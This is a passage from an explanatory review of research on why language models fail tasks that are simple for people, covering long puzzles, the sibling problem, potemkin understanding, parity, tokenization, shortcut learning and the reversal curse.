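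Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini became less consistent in their errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. A failure at the end of a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Long puzzles

Length is central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that the press widely reported as showing the limits of AI reasoning. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

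On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as their reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

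One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the failures to the answer format. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move, so no model could have written out the full list. When asked instead for a program that prints the solution, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 wrote one with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. But the token limit doesn't explain why the models already deteriorated sharply at around eight disks, since the 255 moves needed for eight fit easily within it.

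Occasional mistakes could produce such a collapse even without a limit on output. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never recovers from a mistake. It will finish the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. It still failed at around eight disks, and they inferred that output limits were not the whole problem. That seems right, but splitting the task doesn't change the total number of moves, so errors would still accumulate. They also report that failures on the larger puzzles came early, which a constant error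 rate per move doesn't predict.

They also found a plain error in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs, but the puzzle has no solution with three seats and more than five pairs. With a four-seat boat, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work.

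These results don't show much of a dissociation between hard and simple tasks. Writing the Hanoi program doesn't involve carrying out its steps, although a person who could write it could surely follow it for eight disks, given patience. And the eight-disk solution contains the seven-disk one, so a model that manages seven and fails eight has failed the harder task. The closest thing to a reversal came on simple puzzles, where reasoning models sometimes did worse than their ordinary versions. Shojaee and colleagues observed that the reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones.

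### Errors on questions that people expect to be easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether the questions people find hard are also the ones models fail. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They used a survey to estimate how hard people expect each question to be, measured as the percentage of people they would expect to fail it. They also worded the questions in 15 different ways for each kind of task.

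For nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as the expected difficulty for humans rose. But Zhou and colleagues found no difficulty level low enough for the models to be reliable. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on the easier science questions, where it was almost perfect.

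In a second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were correct and reliably caught errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams. The newer models also declined to answer much less often than the older ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

"Easy" is relative here too. The easiest of the three geography examples that Zhou and colleagues give asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, and its difficulty is about 92 out of 100. In most of these tasks, answering a hard question also doesn't involve answering an easier one. Unscrambling a 16-letter word doesn't involve unscrambling a three-letter one, and knowing the surroundings of one city doesn't require knowing those of another. The failures therefore aren't paradoxical, but they do upset a reasonable expectation, which is a problem for anyone relying on the answers.

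In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single failure can't show whether a model lacks an ability or just made an occasional mistake.

### The same problem with different numbers

The clearest evidence that some failures aren't just slips comes from a problem about siblings. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions that differ only in the numbers, none above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times (*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*).

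GPT-4o did best among the conventional models, averaging 59% correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. Many others scored close to zero. Despite its 48% average, GPT-4 was nearly always right with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another. On the versions that models found hard, their answers clustered on particular wrong values, so taking the most common answer from repeated attempts would have given a wrong value.

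Nezhurina and colleagues then tested the skills that the problem requires. They kept the opening sentence but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question, *M* + 1. Models that had done very badly on the original did well on all three, and their scores barely changed between versions. They could handle the family relations, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps to solve the original problem.

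A model can consistently solve the parts of a problem and still fail the whole. Failing one version of the problem after solving another is more damaging, because both versions require exactly the same reasoning. A model that had learned to count Alice among her brother's sisters should still count her when she has four sisters instead of two. People may also forget Alice, but it is hard to imagine someone doing so only for certain numbers. GPT-4's near-perfect score on one version was therefore poor evidence that it had a method for solving the problem.

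The effect doesn't appear on every simple problem. Nezhurina and colleagues note that GPT-4o does well on GSM-Symbolic, another test that varies the numbers in school problems. Whether a model has seen a problem in training also matters. They published the sibling problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released that June. It solved the published problem almost every time but did far worse on an unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob. A small Llama model showed the same pattern after they trained it on the original problem.

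The tests of reasoning models used newer variants of the AIW problem. One, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on AIW Friends with scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
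| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The last row shows one of the starkest contrasts in this literature. Competition problems don't contain the problem about friends, so they presuppose the ability to solve it only in the everyday sense, but a score of 0.3% is too low to be an occasional slip. That score isn't typical of the strongest models of the time. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on the newer variants, and their scores varied only weakly with the numbers in the problem, though Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that similar problems were in the training data. All the models date from 2023 to 2025.

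### Defining a concept and using it

In the sibling problem, models succeed and fail at the same task. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two ways of showing that one understands a concept. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, but when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

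"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misjudged whether the concept applied in about 27.5% of examples. The paper gives this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

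Mancoridis and colleagues base their explanation on how exams work for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and only one such function is correct. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a small "keystone" set of well-chosen questions can rule out every human misunderstanding. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and it can then answer the keystone questions correctly with the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

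This framework explains well why an exam that works for people might not work for a model, but it is more doubtful that definitions are good keystones. People also misapply concepts they can define. Some who can define an even number still call 798 odd. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would avoid the models' errors, but didn't measure whether they would. Some of the tasks are also harder than the definitions. A Shakespearean sonnet takes one sentence to define, but few people who can define it could write a passable one.

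Occasional mistakes also count as potemkins under this scoring, at least in the generation task, where each model produced one example per concept. A stricter check by Mancoridis and colleagues has the same weakness. They added correctly classified examples to the keystone, then required ten further correct answers, and found that this helped only modestly. But a model that is right 95% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only about 60% of the time.

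Their most informative experiment has each model judge examples it produced itself. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, which suggests an unstable grasp of the concepts, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 misjudged about 23% of the examples in the main test. Its own examples were probably clearer cases, but a model this consistent is unlikely to be making mostly random errors. Either it consistently misapplies some concepts, or it disagrees with the annotators. Such disagreement is possible for the psychological biases, where behavioural scientists had to decide which biases appeared in Reddit posts.

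Defining a concept doesn't logically require the ability to use it. Definitions are common in models' training text, and a model can reproduce one without checking any example against it. A correct definition is strong evidence of understanding in people mostly because people seldom learn so many definitions without also using them.

### Solving a problem and grading a solution

The sibling and concept tests predate the models of 2026. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra, could notice flawed mathematical reasoning, an ability much closer to what these models do best. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had another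 model write a circular argument. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also recognised at least 90.5% of the flawless solutions and at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right, o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. The frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave full marks to 17% to 48% of the damaged solutions.

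Some of these full marks are defensible. One circular solution claims that a toy collection must contain 20 trucks because of an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra dismissed the jargon as harmless and credited the student with an equation that isn't in the solution. But the solution does include the fact that 20 and its double add up to 60, the total number of vehicles, and a lenient teacher might accept that as a check. The models did worst at noticing deleted steps, and people were close to chance on those too.

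Sun and colleagues also tested 195 adults, on school-level problems only. The adults solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with right answers, a much smaller drop than in the models. However, they marked down about 17% of the flawless solutions. Average accuracy on flawless and flawed solutions was 79% for the adults, at least 71% for GPT-5 and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5, even though the models also faced harder problems. Claude Fable 5 is uneven, but it beats these adults at both solving and grading. GPT-5's grading is weak compared with the adults' grading as well as with its own problem solving.

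ConsisEval takes its easy mathematics questions from the same collection of school problems. Yang and colleagues assumed that humans are 100% consistent in theory, leaving carelessness aside. Adults who get a fifth of such problems wrong would be much less consistent than that in practice.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the models' failure to judging solutions by their final answers instead of checking the steps. To test this, they took damaged solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the bad reasoning unchanged. This changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts to rejections, depending on the model.

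Solving a problem doesn't generally include grading someone else's solution, so a student can learn to solve problems without much practice at grading. It is more puzzling when a model accepts a solution to a problem from which a premise has been removed. Nobody can solve such a problem from the information given, so a grader who tried to solve it would discover the flaw. The model's strongest skill, solving problems, should have been enough to expose it.

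## Is a task that is simple for people also simple for a network to learn?

A model may do well at competition mathematics but miscount tangled ropes because counting the ropes is harder for it, even though it is easier for people. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a task is hard for a network is that the network fails it. It needs an independent account of what makes a task hard for a network, and the best one available comes from research on how networks learn.

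### What networks learn first

Gradient descent, the usual name for training by small changes to the weights, tends to find simple patterns first. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-way choices, such as whether a picture shows an animal or an object. They compared each network with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. To measure how much of the network's success the linear classifier accounts for, they used

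$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

Here *Y* is the correct label, *F* is the network's answer and *L* is the linear classifier's answer. *I*(*F*;*Y*) is the information the network's answer carries about the label, and the second term is the information it adds once *L* is known.

In one task, a network had to sort ten kinds of photograph into two groups of five kinds each. By the time it performed as well as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. An equally informative random classifier would have accounted for only 31%. The network later learned more complex patterns, but it kept what it had learned in the linear phase.

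In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which properties of images matter early in training. They made imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation kept only the average value of each pixel within a class and the way pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on these shapeless images classified real photographs as well as a network trained on the photographs themselves. Networks trained on two more realistic imitations, which also preserved relations among larger groups of pixels, did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

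In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. They edited pictures from one class so that the pixel averages and the pairwise relations between pixels matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% expected by chance. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on images with every pixel drawn independently than on real images, although people would surely find the real ones easier.

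Language models also learn simpler statistics first. Belrose and colleagues used artificial text to test copies of the Pythia language models saved at different points in training. The models' predictions first fitted text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens (words or word fragments), and later fitted text that reproduced the frequencies of pairs. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same progression in image generators.

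The reason for this order is less certain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks may be biased towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the data rather than towards simple ones, and that in nature the frequent patterns happen to be the ones that simple statistics describe. Under either explanation, a pattern is easy to learn early if a network can detect it from a few inputs at a time, regardless of how easy it is to state in words.

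### Majority and odd numbers

Given three yes/no inputs, a child who can count to three can tell whether most are yes and whether the number of yeses is odd.

| A | B | C | Are most yes? | Is the number of yeses odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no | yes |
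| no | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no |

Input A matches the majority answer in six of the eight rows. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the correlation between them is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. The same holds for B and C. A learner that uses only A is already right 75% of the time, and giving some weight to B and C will improve it further, so it can reach the full rule through a series of small adjustments.

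For the odd-number question, A matches the answer in four rows and differs in four, so its correlation with the answer is 0. Knowing B as well doesn't help, because whatever A and B are, C decides the answer. A learner that has found two of the three relevant inputs therefore scores no better than one that has found none.

Computer scientists call the odd-number question parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain that parity is hard because a learner that guesses which inputs matter gets no feedback from its accuracy unless it has guessed the whole set correctly. They still found that many kinds of network learn small cases, with up to 30 random inputs, of which two, three or four determine the answer. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

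Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of the training and then rose abruptly. No run succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the networks were searching at random. Barak and colleagues showed that training adjusts the weights on the relevant inputs slightly more strongly from the start, and these adjustments add up long before accuracy improves. But the number of training steps needed grows steeply with the number of relevant inputs. Among 30 inputs, there are 435 possible pairs and 27,405 possible groups of four.

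A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of *k* relevant inputs exactly with *k* + 1 hidden units. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that when *k* is large, gradient descent with added random noise barely improves such a network unless the number of steps grows exponentially with *k*. The proof covers one simple architecture and one way of measuring error, and researchers have designed contrived networks that do learn parity.

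Parity is hard for a neural network because the network learns by small corrections. A computer can learn it easily with a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, which finds the relevant inputs from roughly as many examples as there are inputs. In this case, then, we can explain why the task is harder for a network than for people without relying on the network's observed failures.

### Functions that a transformer can compute but not learn

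Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from the others. Transformers have the same trouble with parity, and Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trace it to a property called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function *f* at an input *x* is the number of single inputs that would change the answer if flipped:

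$$s(x,f)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus n})\right|^2$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs, *f* gives 0 or 1, and *x*^⊕n is *x* with its *n*th input flipped. In the table, flipping any input changes the answer to the odd-number question, so its sensitivity is 3 in every row. The sensitivity of the majority question is 0 when all three inputs agree and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. As *N* grows, the majority question has a sensitivity of 0 for most combinations of inputs, because flipping one input can change the majority only when the inputs are almost evenly split.

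Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs, if the inputs are long enough. The weight settings that compute parity take up zero volume in the space of possible settings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) adds that the settings that compute highly sensitive functions are brittle, meaning that a small change in the weights usually gives a much less sensitive function.

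The same proof covers an even simpler task, reporting the first input and ignoring the rest. Flipping the first input always changes the answer, so no combination of inputs has a sensitivity of 0, and Kövér and colleagues classify the task as unlearnable. In their experiments, transformers reliably learn majority, which requires looking at every input and which people would find harder than reporting the first one.

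A chatbot may still be able to repeat the first word of a sentence. The theorem requires one set of weights to be right, by a fixed margin of confidence, on inputs of every length, while real models only process inputs of limited length. It also describes the start of training, although Kövér and colleagues observed that the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

Sensitivity may also help explain why models fail to trace tangled ropes. Switching strands at any one crossing changes where the rope ends, so a model can handle most crossings correctly and still reach the wrong end. Recognising a dog is more like a majority vote, because ears, fur and legs each count towards the answer and none is essential. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of these tasks for a vision-language model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

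### Letters, likely words and long multiplication

Some differences between what people and language models find simple come from the form in which text enters and leaves the network. A person who counts the r's in "strawberry" sees ten letters. A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't encode its spelling. To count the r's, the model must have learned from other text which letters each token contains, and it must then add up the r's across the tokens.

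A reasoning model can avoid this problem by first writing the word out letter by letter, which usually makes each letter a separate token. A model that can run code can count with a one-line program that works on the characters themselves.

A second mismatch comes from training on next-token prediction. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) examines it with simple ciphers such as rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". For a person with a table of letters, every message of the same length is equally easy to decode. The language models of 2023 were better at decoding likely text than unlikely text.

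Suppose a rot-13 message decodes to "wait here until lawn". The first letter of the last word is the only evidence against "dawn", and a model trained to predict text is strongly biased toward "dawn". That bias helps with most messages but makes an error more likely here. *Embers of Autoregression* concludes from such results that it is remarkable for a system trained to predict words to decode rot-13 at all. Writing the answer one letter at a time makes the model rely less on whole-word predictions, and using a short program to do the decoding avoids them entirely.

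Long multiplication is hard to learn because one digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the question. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652. The final 2 depends only on the 4 and the 8, but the thousands digit, 6, depends on all eight digits and includes carries from the columns to its right. Changing 1,234 to 1,235 makes the thousands digit 2, and changing it to 2,234 makes it 4. As with parity, you can infer very little about the thousands digit from any single digit of the question.

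A model that answers a multiplication problem at once also has to write the leftmost digits first, even though the carries come from the right. Written working breaks the problem into steps that each involve only a few digits. Parity can be broken up in the same way, because each running answer depends only on the previous one and the next input. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that such intermediate steps let a transformer solve parity efficiently. With a calculator or a program, a network can multiply numbers of any practical length exactly without having learned to multiply.

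How hard letter counting or multiplication is for a model depends on whether it must answer immediately, can write out its working, or can use tools. Researchers who compare models with people should allow both the same aids, because few adults could multiply two four-digit numbers without paper.

### Same or different

The way a network is trained can also change how hard a task is for it. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a very basic judgement, whether two things are the same. They gave a small network pairs of symbols, where each symbol was a list of random numbers, and tested it on symbols it had never seen.

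Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. Two of them respond to the sum of the symbols and two to the difference. If the symbols are identical, the difference is zero, only the sum units respond, and the network answers "same". If the symbols differ, both kinds respond, so the difference units must have more influence on the output. When they have ρ times as much, the network recognises a different pair with probability

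$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\rho)$$

which is 50% for ρ = 1 and about 94% for ρ = 10.

Whether training finds this solution depends on a setting that Tong and Pehlevan call richness, which controls how far the hidden units move from their random starting weights. In rich training, the units adapted to the task and formed the sum and difference patterns. The theory predicts about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, however many numbers each symbol contains, and simulations agreed closely.

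In "lazy" training, the hidden units hardly change, and the network only learns how to combine their random responses. It can still succeed, because the statistics of matching pairs of symbols differ slightly from those of non-matching pairs. But the number of training symbols it needs may grow with the square of the symbols' length. Tong and Pehlevan call the rich solution conceptual and the lazy one perceptual, terms they take from research on how animals learn such tasks.

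Tong and Pehlevan then used images. In one test, the network had to determine whether two shapes, each made of five squares, were the same, allowing for rotation. Earlier researchers had found that a plain network did no better than chance on this task unless they trained it in stages. Tong and Pehlevan's plain network learned it without stages when they trained it richly. But when the network had to determine whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, moderately rich training worked best and the richest training worked worst, possibly because of overfitting.

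The rich network had less trouble with sameness than the lazy network, even though both had the same architecture and training examples. The lazy network's results alone would have suggested that the task is hard for neural networks in general. A claim like that therefore needs evidence from more than one training method.

### Do models represent how hard people find a problem?

If models have their own order of difficulty, researchers should be able to measure how much it differs from the human one. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for both orders inside 60 language models. They trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a network's internal activity as input, to estimate each problem's difficulty before the model began to answer.

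Each probe's score is the rank correlation between its difficulty estimates and the problems' actual difficulty, where 1 means both put the problems in exactly the same order. The best probe reached 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming problems, where difficulty was rated by how people performed. For school mathematics problems, where difficulty was rated by how language models performed, the best probe reached only 0.58.

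This comparison varied both the problems and the ratings, so it can't separate their effects. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same competition problems for both ratings. Probes ranked the problems by human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and by the model's own success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. The table shows the results for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning, alongside a baseline that uses only the words in the problem.

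| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from internal activity | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words alone | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, from internal activity | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words alone | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The second row makes the first less impressive. Much of what makes a competition problem hard for students shows in its vocabulary, so a model could represent human difficulty well without representing how students think. The lower figures for the model's own success may also partly reflect noise, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts per problem, which allows only six possible values.

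Still, the two kinds of difficulty only partly overlap. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probes predicted for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning to about 0.45 at high reasoning. The probes also predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did.

The signal for difficulty also seems to influence what a model does. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the internal activity of a small mathematics model along the direction their probe had found. Shifting it towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter and more accurate, while shifting it towards "hard" generally made them worse. They tested this on only one model, which sometimes failed by repeating a word until it reached its length limit, so the gain may come largely from stopping the repetition.

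Models are much worse at stating how hard people will find a question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to estimate difficulty in subjects including medicine and mathematics, and found that larger models weren't reliably better. According to The Decoder, the estimates had an average correlation below 0.50 with the actual difficulty, and GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The probing studies used different questions, but the gap suggests that models don't fully use the information in their internal activity.

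### When the harder task contains the simpler one

Differences between what is hard for networks and what is hard for people can explain why a model proves theorems but miscounts ropes, because neither task is part of the other. They explain much less when the task a model fails is part of one it can do.

The majority question contains a smaller one, because when C is no, "are most yes?" has the same answer as "are A and B both yes?" A network that gets all eight rows of the table right has therefore answered the smaller question correctly for every combination of A and B. If it fails when the smaller question is worded differently, either it doesn't recognise the question in its new form, or its method for the larger question never produced an answer to the smaller one that it could output. The difficulty of computing "both" can't explain the failure.

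Some language model failures are of this kind, such as accepting a solution to a problem that lacks a necessary premise. GPT-4's uneven results across versions of the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters are just as hard to explain by a separate order of difficulty, because any ranking based on the reasoning required would rate all the versions as equally difficult.

A defender of the separate order could treat each pair of numbers as a separate task for the model, with its own difficulty, but would then have to give up the claim that the model skipped nothing. If two sisters and four sisters are separate tasks, the model solved one of them without the rule that covers both.

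## How far do shortcut features and shallow associations explain the failures?

When a model solves one version of a problem without the rule that covers every version, the usual explanation is that it relies on a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

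The best-known early examples come from image classifiers. In 2018, Geirhos and other researchers gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A standard classifier labelled it an elephant, whereas people go by the shape and see a cat. Classifiers also rely on backgrounds, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites cases where the same object received different labels in different surroundings. Language models had a similar problem with inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In most training examples where the two sentences share nearly all their words, the second does follow. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen therefore built a test called HANS, which includes pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Models that did well on ordinary inference tests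 scored far below chance on these pairs.

### How a shortcut crowds out the real feature

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, and 95% of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass while 95% of the camels stand on sand. If the network uses only the ground, it gets 95% right, both in training and on new photographs collected in the same way, but only 5% right on photographs with the proportions reversed. The colour of the ground is also simpler to detect than the shape of an animal, so simplicity bias makes the network likely to learn it first.

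It is less obvious why the network doesn't go on to learn the animal's shape as well. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A common choice for two-way decisions is the logistic loss. It depends on the margin *m*, which is positive when the network favours the right label and grows with its confidence:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

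Each example changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this curve, whose size is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Before the network has learned anything, the margin *m* is 0 and *g* is 0.5. Once the ground alone gives an example a margin of 4, *g* is about 0.018, 28 times smaller. Because *g* multiplies the correction to every weight, the corrections to weights that could detect the animal's shape also shrink, even though the network has learned nothing about shape.

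The exceptions, camels on grass and cows on sand, slow this process down. With a cue that is right 95% of the time, a network that uses only the cue minimises its loss at a margin of about 2.9 on the typical photographs and −2.9 on the exceptions. In every hundred photographs, the 95 typical ones then have a *g* of 0.05 each and the five exceptions have 0.95 each. The total is 9.5, compared with 50 at the start, and half of it comes from the exceptions. If the network memorises those photographs individually, that half shrinks too.

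Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other architectures and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs did, because it stops the margin from growing and so keeps the error signal from vanishing.

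*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains just as reliable after training. Researchers can rarely inspect a large language model's training data for such features, so they mostly have to infer shortcuts from the model's behaviour.

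### Facts that work in only one direction

A model learns a shallow association when it links surface patterns to an answer without learning the relation that the answer depends on. The reversal curse is a clear example. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

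The two directions express the same fact, so knowing one should be enough to know the other. Models such as GPT-4 can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, but training a model on the sentence doesn't teach it the reverse.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given only her name. These results are weaker evidence than those from the invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

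The reversal curse comes largely from next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but it doesn't make A more likely after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer trained in one direction gives all candidate names equal scores in the other. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also suggest that the cause is word order rather than a misunderstanding of inverse relations such as "parent" and "child". Showing models facts in both orders nearly removed the gap between the two directions.

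A different training objective also helps. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% of reversed facts right, while Llama got none. Adding more text is less reliable because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They instead trained models on text both forward and backward, keeping names intact.

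A model that passes the reversal test may still lack a single representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of sentences from the text on both sides. When tested on facts about invented celebrities, one model answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and another 45.0%. Both fell to 0% if training never required them to predict the name that came first in the sentence. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, though a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

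A model can learn some reversals without being trained on any reversed facts. Ma and colleagues added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, and a model with a billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. When training on these sentences, the model has to predict "Alice", which fits the result of Coda-Forno and colleagues, but it never has to predict "Alice" from her husband's name.

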